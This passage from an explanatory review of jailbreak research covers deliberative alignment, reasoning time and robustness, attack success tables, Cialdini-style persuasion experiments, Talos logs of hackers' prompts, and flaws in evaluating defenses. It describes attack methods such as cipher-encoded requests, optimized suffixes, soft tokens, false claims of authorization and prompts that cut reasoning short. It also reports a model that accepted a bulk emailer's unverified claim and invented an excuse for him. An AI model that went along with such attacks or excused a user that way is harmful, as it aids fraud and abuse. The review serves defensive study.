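3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model from the first stage on the prompts, chains of thought and answers that remain.
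4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers further prompts, and the scoring model rewards answers that follow the rules.

Deleting the rules in the third stage forces the model to learn what they contain, because it has to produce the same reasoning without seeing them. People write the rules but don't have to write or label any example answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take payments for an adult website without the police tracing them. The user writes the request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded version. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the request, notes that the user wants to avoid the police, applies the rule against helping with wrongdoing and identifies the cipher as a trick. It then refuses. Wei and colleagues would call the cipher a case of mismatched generalization. The model counters it by decoding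 the request into plain language, which safety training does cover.

OpenAI compared o1 with three other 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported that o1 had a better trade-off between refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. The models differ in many ways besides deliberative alignment, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from it.

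### Why reasoning might help, and how it might not

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes work mainly through the few template tokens just before the answer. In a reasoning model, a chain of thought separates those tokens from the answer, so the suffix has to keep its effect throughout a chain that differs from one run to the next. If the chain restates the request in plain words, the model can also draw on that restatement when it writes the answer. These points about reasoning models are inferences, since the hijacking experiments did not include such models.

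A chain of thought could similarly weaken persuasion by reducing an elaborate paragraph to its core request. Zeng and colleagues' summarizer did this with a separate model and stopped nearly all persuasive prompts. But the summarizer discarded the user's reasons, while a reasoning model considers them. It has to, because many safety rules depend on the user's purpose. For example, a security tester may legitimately need help that a burglar should not get.

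A persuasive prompt can exploit a model's safety reasoning by supplying a false premise. For example, if a rule permits help for authorized testers, a model that believes a false claim of authorization can apply the rule correctly and still give a harmful answer. Reasoning for longer won't reveal who the user is. A gibberish suffix contains no such premise, so reasoning may well protect better against gibberish than against a plausible lie.

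### Reasoning time and optimized attacks

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini become harder to attack when they reason for longer. The researchers changed only the amount of reasoning, without training the models against the attacks or warning them beforehand.

Many of the tests used arithmetic, where it is clear whether an attack has worked. The model received a problem and a block of text it had been told to ignore. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

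The optimized attack in these tests used *soft tokens*, which are vectors inserted directly into the attacker's block instead of text. For training problems $x_i$, Zaremba and colleagues sampled chains of thought $c_i$ from the model and searched for vectors $\delta$ that maximize

$$\sum_i \log p\left(c_i,\, \tilde{y}_i \mid x_i, \delta\right)$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the wrong answer that the attacker wants. GCG's objective contains only the start of the answer, while this one also includes the reasoning that comes before it. The vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary token vectors, so the researchers also ran a version that limited them to normal length.

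More reasoning helped against soft tokens in almost every task, but an attacker who could insert enough of them still did well at every level of reasoning tested. Inserting these vectors gives an attacker more freedom than GCG does, but the test is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks because it measured arithmetic errors, not harmful answers.

Zaremba and colleagues also used a fluent attacker, a language model that made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure, much like PAIR. Longer reasoning made this attack less successful on the arithmetic tasks too, so it helped against both optimized vectors and ordinary language, at least where the rules were unambiguous.

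### Human jailbreaks and ambiguous requests

Longer reasoning also helped against known jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers with 60 forbidden requests. For each request, they averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the responses, which roughly measures how the model does against an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best. Safety by this measure rose almost steadily with reasoning time.

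Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
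| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level doubled the number of attempts testers needed, to 23. The gain is real but modest, since needing 23 attempts won't stop a determined person. The three middle levels hardly differ, and small differences mean little with only 20 successes per level.

Extra reasoning gave little protection in a test where the fluent attacker could freely reword forbidden requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually removed the harmful intent early on. In one case, it turned a request for help hiding a dangerous plan into a general question about online privacy. Zaremba and colleagues argue that the model had not really failed, because its rules allow answers to such questions and the automated judge was comparing the answers with the original request. They give a similar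 explanation for requests reworded in the past tense. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance reached a 25% success rate on these requests, compared with less than 5% on the original wording.

They have a point, as some of these answers contained nothing dangerous. But a good persuasive rewrite works by asking for useful information in a form that the rules permit, so a model that applied its rules perfectly would still answer. More reasoning about the same rules probably won't help, but better rules might, and so might a system that looks at a user's other requests.

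Reasoning also creates new weaknesses. Human testers found a prompt that makes the model reason less, which worked well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview. A provider can at least watch for unusually short reasoning. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, at every level except the lowest. Zaremba and colleagues think the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker could try to cause on purpose.

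Two later papers found that this benefit is conditional. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 more robust, but makes them less robust if attackers can access the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds most to models that are already robust, and proposes that it helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the training data. If so, reasoning does not replace training on varied attacks, and it may help least against attacks that look unfamiliar.

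### Thirteen attacks on ten models

The Security Cube, the benchmark described in the previous section, also ran its attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025. The table gives attack success rates in percent for seven of them.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen 2.5 Max | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 3 235B | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive (template and optimized suffix) | 95 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 5 |
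| GPTFuzzer (varied templates) | 92.5 | 88.5 | 15.5 | 64 | 56 | 9 | 1 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.5 | 63.5 | 61.5 | 33.5 | 66 | 10 | 15 |
| PAIR (rewrites) | 67.5 | 54 | 47.5 | 54.5 | 80 | 16.5 | 14 |
| ReNeLLM (rewritten and nested requests) | 83 | 86.5 | 0 | 27 | 81 | 68.5 | 79.5 |
| ActorBreaker (multi-turn) | 70 | 69.5 | 73 | 25 | 64.5 | 53 | 35.5 |
| Average of all 13 attacks | 59.2 | 61.6 | 35.1 | 23.6 | 61.8 | 16.8 | 23.2 |

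o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted both LLM-Adaptive and persuasion far better than GPT-3.5 did. Xu and colleagues suggest three causes: deliberative alignment, extensive testing by outside attackers, and several layers of safety measures. Their own list of training methods mentions deliberative alignment only for o1-mini, though, and gives safeguards and human feedback for Claude.

Qwen 2.5 Max is the most informative model on whether defenses against optimized prompts carry over to persuasion. LLM-Adaptive's template and suffix never worked on it, yet persuasion succeeded 61.5% of the time, about as often as on GPT-3.5. Whatever stopped LLM-Adaptive gave no visible protection against persuasion. o1-mini and Claude resisted both attacks, possibly because they reason. But Qwen 3 235B can also reason before answering and did as badly as the older models, though it may have run without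 its reasoning mode. The ability to reason is probably not enough without training that applies it to safety.

ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside a harmless-looking task, such as completing code. It still worked on 68.5% of requests to o1-mini and 79.5% to Claude, but on none to Qwen 2.5 Max. Such uneven results would be strange if reasoning gave general protection. Perhaps the model reasons about the harmless-looking task without examining what the finished work would contain.

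These models also differ in size, training data and developer, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning. It also doesn't include pure gibberish attacks. LLM-Adaptive normally tunes its suffix using the target's token probabilities, and some providers may not reveal these, which would weaken the attack for reasons unrelated to the model's training. Xu and colleagues ran two more experiments to check whether newer models had seen the test requests in training, and concluded that this could not explain the improvement.

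An attack's success rate can also change greatly with the model's system prompt. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B a system prompt describing an ordinary personality, and the success rate of the same LLM-Adaptive prompts rose from 2% to 58%. Another personality lowered AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. All seven models in the study date from 2023 or 2024 and none is a reasoning model, so newer models may be more stable. Still, each figure in the table describes a model in one configuration.

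### System cards from 2026

Newer models have improved further, by their developers' own measurements. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra is also more robust over longer interactions. The company credits new training techniques for robustness, so the gain may not come from more or better reasoning. A single refusal rate for a whole collection of jailbreaks also can't show whether suffixes and persuasion became equally difficult.

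In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests on Claude.ai. These tests covered harmful requests in general, so they provide little evidence about optimized prompts.

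Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the related model Fable 5.1, but that result describes the whole product, not just the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* explains that the earlier Fable 5 came with classifiers that restrict its use in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. When classifiers are in place, the success or failure of a defense is weak evidence about the model's own reasoning.

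### Persuasion experiments on reasoning models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested persuasion on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers, most of them at the Wharton School, asked the models how to make six regulated substances. They based their persuasive prompts on seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on influence, and paired each prompt with a control of similar length and tone. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

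A language model graded each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help, and its grades correlated fairly well with those of two people (about 0.73). The table shows the average rate of compliance.

| Principle | How it works | Control | Persuasion | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model first answers an easier, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | The request comes from someone close, such as a sister | 23% | 45% | 22 |
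| Social proof | Others commonly do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | The request comes from a famous expert | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | The user offers praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favor | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

Persuasion increased compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment had by far the largest effect. Its persuasive version adds an earlier exchange in which the model helps with something similar, so it resembles a short Crescendo attack more than an argument. Excluding commitment, the average increase was about 12 points.

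The control rates range from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than any single principle produced. Part of this spread comes from the framing each control shares with its persuasive version. For example, the social proof control already mentions that university courses commonly discuss the synthesis. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles because the effects depend heavily on exact wording.

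The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which makes a small effect easier to detect. The results therefore apply to borderline requests. Persuasion may have much less effect on requests that a model firmly refuses, as one would hope it does with requests about weapons.

*Call Me A Jerk* (2025), an earlier version of the study, tested GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before answering. Persuasion raised the model's compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant but not immune. The claim that they are more resistant is less certain than the claim that they are not immune, because the earlier study used a different model and an easier request, to insult the user. A fairer test would run the same model with and without reasoning.

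In some conversations, the chain of thought described the tactic, as in "the user is trying to butter me up". Deliberative alignment should produce this kind of reasoning, and praise was among the weakest tactics. Subtler appeals may be harder to spot. The experiment included no optimized suffixes, so it can't show whether these models resist gibberish better than persuasion.

### What real attackers wrote

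People who misuse AI seldom seem to need attacks as elaborate as those in these studies. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs and other files that hackers had left exposed. The files came from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

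Talos found that attackers usually just said they had permission to do what they were asking for, and it found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. They claimed to own the target systems, or described an attack as a security competition or a "bug bounty", a program that pays people to report flaws. Some split a harmful project across several sessions and files. Others wrote blanket permission into files that the model reads at the start of each session. One group built a platform that described its tasks in neutral verbs, which hid the full purpose from the models working on them.

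Some models resisted, but often too late to matter. An operator of tools for flooding websites with traffic first said he was testing his own home network. The model built the basic tools, then resisted more and more strongly as signs appeared that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

These logs can't provide a success rate because Talos doesn't count how many requests the models refused. The logs also come from people careless enough to expose their files, and more skilled attackers may use other methods and leave fewer traces. Nor do the logs show how much the models reasoned about safety, or whether they had training like deliberative alignment.

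One case nevertheless shows how a persuader can exploit a model's reasoning. A man was sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses, and the model called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up for his service. When he claimed that they were former users, the model accepted this without proof and withdrew its objection. It even added an excuse of its own, suggesting that the other companies' names on the datasets were just labels his team had chosen. But elsewhere in the logs, he had described those datasets as separate outside audiences. The model might have caught the contradiction if it had reasoned more carefully and tested his claim instead of defending it.

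## How tests can overstate carry-over

The bulk emailer in the Talos logs changed his story when the model objected. Many tests of defenses use attackers that can't adapt in this way, so a defense can seem to stop both gibberish and persuasion when it only stops some old prompts. Tests can also overstate carry-over if researchers average over unequal attacks, ignore harmless requests that the model refuses, test too few requests or trust an unreliable judge.

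### Fixed attacks

Fixed tests reuse prompts that worked on an earlier model, while adaptive attacks search for new prompts that beat the defense being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

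The defenses included protective instructions, extra training, filters and hidden checks that an attacker supposedly doesn't know about. For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from four families:

- a gradient search over tokens (GCG)
- an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning
- an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the best prompts so far
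- human testers

Only two of the 12 defenses were tested against jailbreaks. The other 10 address *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI system reads while working for a user. One of the two jailbreak defenses, RPO, adds optimized protective text to the prompt. GCG succeeded against it 96% of the time, and the reinforcement learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time. Success rates without a defense can't exceed 100%, so RPO lowered them by at most 4 and 2 percentage points.

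The reinforcement learning attacker succeeded on every HarmBench request against circuit breakers, the other jailbreak defense. PAIR had succeeded on at most 23.3% in the original tests. The new attacker had several advantages over PAIR. It received a description of the defense, revised each prompt over five rounds, repeated this in 32 sessions per request and updated its own weights. Its score came partly from HarmBench's classifier, which it could have learned to fool, but Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

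Fixed prompts can also fail against a model with no added defense. In the prompt injection tests on GPT-5 Mini without an added defense, a standard attack never worked, while the evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time. Testing a defense on that model with the standard attack would have revealed nothing about the defense, because the attack's success rate was already 0%.

People still did better than the search. In a prompt injection competition with more than 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%.

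Tests can overstate carry-over when they pair a strong gibberish attack with a weak persuasive one. Suppose researchers test a suffix defense by running GCG directly on the defended model, but reuse persuasive prompts written for a different model. Some of those prompts will fail regardless of the defense, so its protection will seem to extend to persuasion.

A persuasion defense can get the same undeserved credit if GCG is the weak attack. GCG usually tries to make the answer begin with words like "Sure, here". Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measured how unlikely such an opening was when 25 models answered a harmless request. It was especially unlikely for several models with added defenses, including circuit breakers and continuous adversarial training (CAT). GCG may do badly against these models partly because it aims for an opening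 they are unlikely to produce. The defense isn't always the cause, though, because the opening was almost as unlikely for the original Llama 3 8B as for its circuit-breaker version.

Small technical mistakes can weaken GCG too. When Beyer and colleagues failed to account for an invisible whitespace token at the start of Llama 2's answers, the attack's success rate after 250 steps fell from 91% to 63%. If this mistake affected only the defended model in a comparison, the defense would appear to reduce the success rate by 31%.

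### Averages and the worst case

An average success rate depends on which attacks researchers include. The 16 text attacks in HarmBench succeed 19% of the time on average against R2D2, the model trained on GCG suffixes. Seven of those attacks use optimized suffixes, and without them the average is 31%. The most successful attack, TAP, works 61% of the time.

The worst-case rate avoids this problem. If attack $i$ succeeds on a share $p_i$ of the requests, the worst-case rate $W$ satisfies

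$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; W \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

Where $W$ falls in this range depends on how much the attacks' successes overlap.

In the tests reported in *MIXAT*, GCG succeeded against R2D2 on none of 40 requests, persuasive prompts (PAP) succeeded on 26 (65%), and at least one of the seven attacks succeeded on 31 (77.5%, the worst-case rate). Direct requests, PAIR and TAP added two requests to PAP's 26, and the remaining attacks added three more. Handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on 18 requests, but other attacks also succeeded on at least 15 of these.

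R2D2 looks much more effective when measured by its average attack success rate than by its worst-case rate. Across the seven attacks, the average was 21% for R2D2 and 90% for undefended Zephyr, a relative reduction of 77%. The worst-case rate fell only from 100% to 77.5%, a relative reduction of 22.5%. The worst-case rate is more relevant when an attacker can try all seven attacks.

### Refusing harmless requests

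Over-refusal can look like carry-over. Suppose a defense makes a model refuse a random 60% of the prompts it would otherwise have answered. Both kinds of attack then succeed about 60% less often, so carry-over looks perfect even though the defense doesn't distinguish attacks from harmless prompts.

XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop, gives a rough check. The table uses the results in *MIXAT* to compare the measured reductions with those we would expect if models refused attacks at random, as often as they refuse XSTest requests.

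| Model and training | XSTest requests answered | Reduction from random refusal | GCG reduction | PAP reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, undefended | 98.8% | | | |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 33.6% | 66% | 100% | 26% |
| Zephyr 7B, PAP only | 94.0% | 5% | 35% | 97% |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 74.0% | 25% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 40.0% | 59% | 53% | 100% |

R2D2 refused about two-thirds of the harmless requests but stopped only a quarter of the persuasive attacks that had worked on Zephyr. Refusing two-thirds of all requests at random would have stopped more of those attacks. After training on PAP alone, Zephyr answered harmless requests almost as often as before, so blanket refusal can't explain why it resists persuasion.

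MixAT did much better than random refusal against both attacks on Zephyr, but no better than random refusal against GCG on Llama 3 8B. Zephyr also makes MixAT look less restrictive than it usually is. The other five models trained with MixAT answered only 40% to 59% of the XSTest requests, down from at least 94% before training.

A comparison is fairer when the two models have similar refusal rates. Zephyr answered 94.0% of XSTest after training on persuasive rewrites alone and 93.6% when the training also perturbed the rewrites' embeddings. A higher refusal rate therefore can't explain why the perturbations cut GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5%.

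A single training run can be misleading, however. Three Zephyr models trained with MixAT, differing only in random seed, answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest requests. The worst-case attack rate over PAIR and GCG was 12.5% for all three, so the models that refused more requests were no better protected on this measure.

XSTest covers only part of the problem because its requests are short and plainly worded. A fair test also needs harmless requests in the style of each attack, such as a persuasive appeal for ordinary medical information or a cooking question followed by gibberish. Otherwise a defense could refuse everything in an unusual style without penalty. Tests of trained models also need the control that Sheshadri and colleagues used, a model given the same refusal training without perturbations.

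### Small samples and repeated runs

With 40 requests, three successes give a rate of 7.5%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, its two ends are

$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left(k + \frac{z^2}{2} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}\right)$$

where $z = 1.96$ gives a 95% interval. Three successes in 40 give a range of about 2.6% to 19.9%. Even no successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 8.8%.

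Such a sample is large enough to show that R2D2 is weaker against PAP than against GCG. The interval for PAP's 65% success rate runs from about 50% to 78%, far above any plausible rate for GCG. But the sample is too small for many finer comparisons. For example, adding GCG samples to MixAT lowered GCG's success on Zephyr from five requests to one, but the intervals for the two results overlap considerably (5.5% to 26.1% and 0.4% to 12.9%).

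Beyer and colleagues find that small datasets are common in this field, with some evaluations using only 40 or 50 requests. They calculate that key results in OpenAI's deliberative alignment paper would be inconclusive if based only on public datasets. They acknowledge that small studies are cheaper and can still reveal large effects.

The intervals also leave out chance variation between attack runs. *MIXAT* reports three runs of PAIR against the same CAT model, with success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. The rate against undefended Zephyr in the first run was 97.5%. Relative to that rate, the three results would be reductions of 56%, 82% and 95%, so a researcher who ran PAIR once could have concluded that protection carried over partly or almost completely, depending on the run. Rates for very weak and very strong models varied much less.

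### Two evaluations of R2D2

Luck and small samples may help explain why tests of R2D2 disagree so much. The table compares undefended Zephyr with R2D2 in three tests. The first column comes from Mazeika and colleagues' full results on HarmBench's standard test requests, and the other two come from *MIXAT*.

| Attack | HarmBench standard test requests | 40 HarmBench requests | 40 harmful XSTest requests |
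|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% → 0% (100%) | 85% → 0% (100%) | Not tested |
| PAIR | 69.2% → 57.2% (17%) | 97.5% → 7.5% (92%) | 90% → 87.5% (3%) |
| TAP | 84.3% → 78.6% (7%) | 85% → 15% (82%) | 80% → 62.5% (22%) |
| PAP | 29.3% → 20.3% (31%) | 87.5% → 65% (26%) | 60% → 55% (8%) |

Judging by the middle column alone, training on suffixes protects very well against PAIR and TAP. The other two columns show little protection.

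The PAP results probably differ because the two evaluations tested and scored the attack differently. Mazeika and colleagues used five persuasion techniques and averaged over all the prompts. The later evaluation used ten and apparently counted a request as broken if any of the ten prompts worked. If each prompt had an independent 20% chance of working, at least one of ten would work 89% of the time. The actual figure of 65% is lower, as expected if some requests resist every technique.

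The results for PAIR and TAP are harder to explain. Sampling error in the requests can't fully explain PAIR's result, because the interval for its three successes ends at 19.9%, far below 57.2%. The later version of PAIR wasn't simply weaker either, since it did better against undefended Zephyr than PAIR did in the original test. The later version used GPT-4o to score its attempts, while Mazeika and colleagues replaced closed models with the open model Mixtral. A different scorer can change which prompts the search keeps.

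The later evaluation also ran the models in a compressed 4-bit form. In a separate check, compression lowered PAIR's success against an adversarially trained Zephyr model from 75% to 65%, so it probably explains only a small part of the gap. The gap could also come from different requests or chance variation between runs. Repeating PAIR several times on the same requests, with both scorers, would help distinguish these causes.

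### Judges that make different mistakes

HarmBench's automated judge agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time on its validation set, but new attacks and defenses can produce answers unlike those in that set. Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's judge with another popular judge on more than five million answers. The judges disagreed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

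*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judge accuracy can fall close to chance when the attack, the model or the type of harmful request changes. Moving the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't solve this. A judge that works well on ordinary harmful answers may therefore be unreliable for comparing how well a defense stops gibberish prompts with how well it stops fluent persuasive attacks.

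Some errors matter more than others. If the true success rate is $p$, and the judge detects a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the measured rate is

$$\hat p = s\,p + f(1-p)$$

If $f$ is zero and $s$ stays constant, missed answers don't affect the relative reduction, but they do if the defense changes how easily the judge recognizes harmful answers. Suppose a defense lowers persuasion's true success rate from 50% to 30%, a reduction of 40%. If it also makes the harmful answers more hedged, so that the judge detects half of them instead of 90%, the measured rate falls from 45% to 15%, a reduction of 67%.

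False alarms, where a judge labels a harmless answer a jailbreak, usually make a defense look worse. They become more likely when an attack gets many attempts and needs only one success. With a false alarm rate of 1% and independent errors, 60 harmless answers would produce at least one apparent jailbreak 45% of the time, compared with 1% for one harmless answer to a single optimized prompt. Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges and having people check a sample of answers, for example 100, for each new attack or defense.

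### A test that would measure carry-over properly

A good test would compare an undefended model with versions defended against gibberish, against persuasion and against both. It would also include the control with ordinary refusal training. The procedure could work as follows:

1. **Match the requests.** Use the same several hundred harmful requests for every attack and model, and keep them out of training. At an observed rate of 10%, 400 requests give an interval of about 7% to 13%, compared with 4% to 23% for 40 requests.
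2. **Fix the rate of false refusals.** Adjust every defense until it refuses the same share of harmless requests, say 5%. Include ordinary questions, persuasive but harmless prompts, and harmless prompts with gibberish attached.
3. **Adapt the attacks at both ends.** Run the suffix search directly on each defended model, with an opening that suits that model. Let the fluent attacker know how the defense works and learn from its failures.
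4. **Include conversations.** Give automated attackers and skilled people a fixed number of turns and restarts, and test the undefended model in the same way.
5. **Give attackers equal budgets.** Set the same limits on computing cost and on the number of answers submitted for judging, and report success as the budget grows.
6. **Repeat and check.** Run each attack several times, train each defense with several random seeds, and have people label a sample of answers without knowing which attack or defense produced them.

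A filter can easily be set to a chosen false refusal rate by moving its threshold. A trained model is harder to adjust, but one method, described in *MIXAT*, multiplies the weight changes from training by a factor between 0 and 1.5. Larger factors generally gave more protection but made the model less useful, so adjusting the factor could bring different models to roughly the same false refusal rate.

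Setting equal budgets takes some care because the attacks use computing power differently. Beyer and colleagues estimate that PAIR, despite its few queries, can take up to 60,000 forward passes for one request, split between the target and the attacker, compared with 256,000 for a standard GCG run. Limiting only the number of answers from the target would favor GCG, which can do nearly all its work before submitting a prompt. Reporting success at several budgets would show whether an attack has stopped improving or merely run out of compute.

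Such a test would take a lot of computing time. MixAT estimates that running GCG on 240 requests would take six days per model on one A100 processor, and omits GCG from its larger evaluation for that reason. A smaller test could use fewer models but keep the full set of requests and both kinds of attack. For each defense, the results should include the relative reduction for gibberish, single fluent prompts and conversations, with intervals, and the worst-case rate across all of them.
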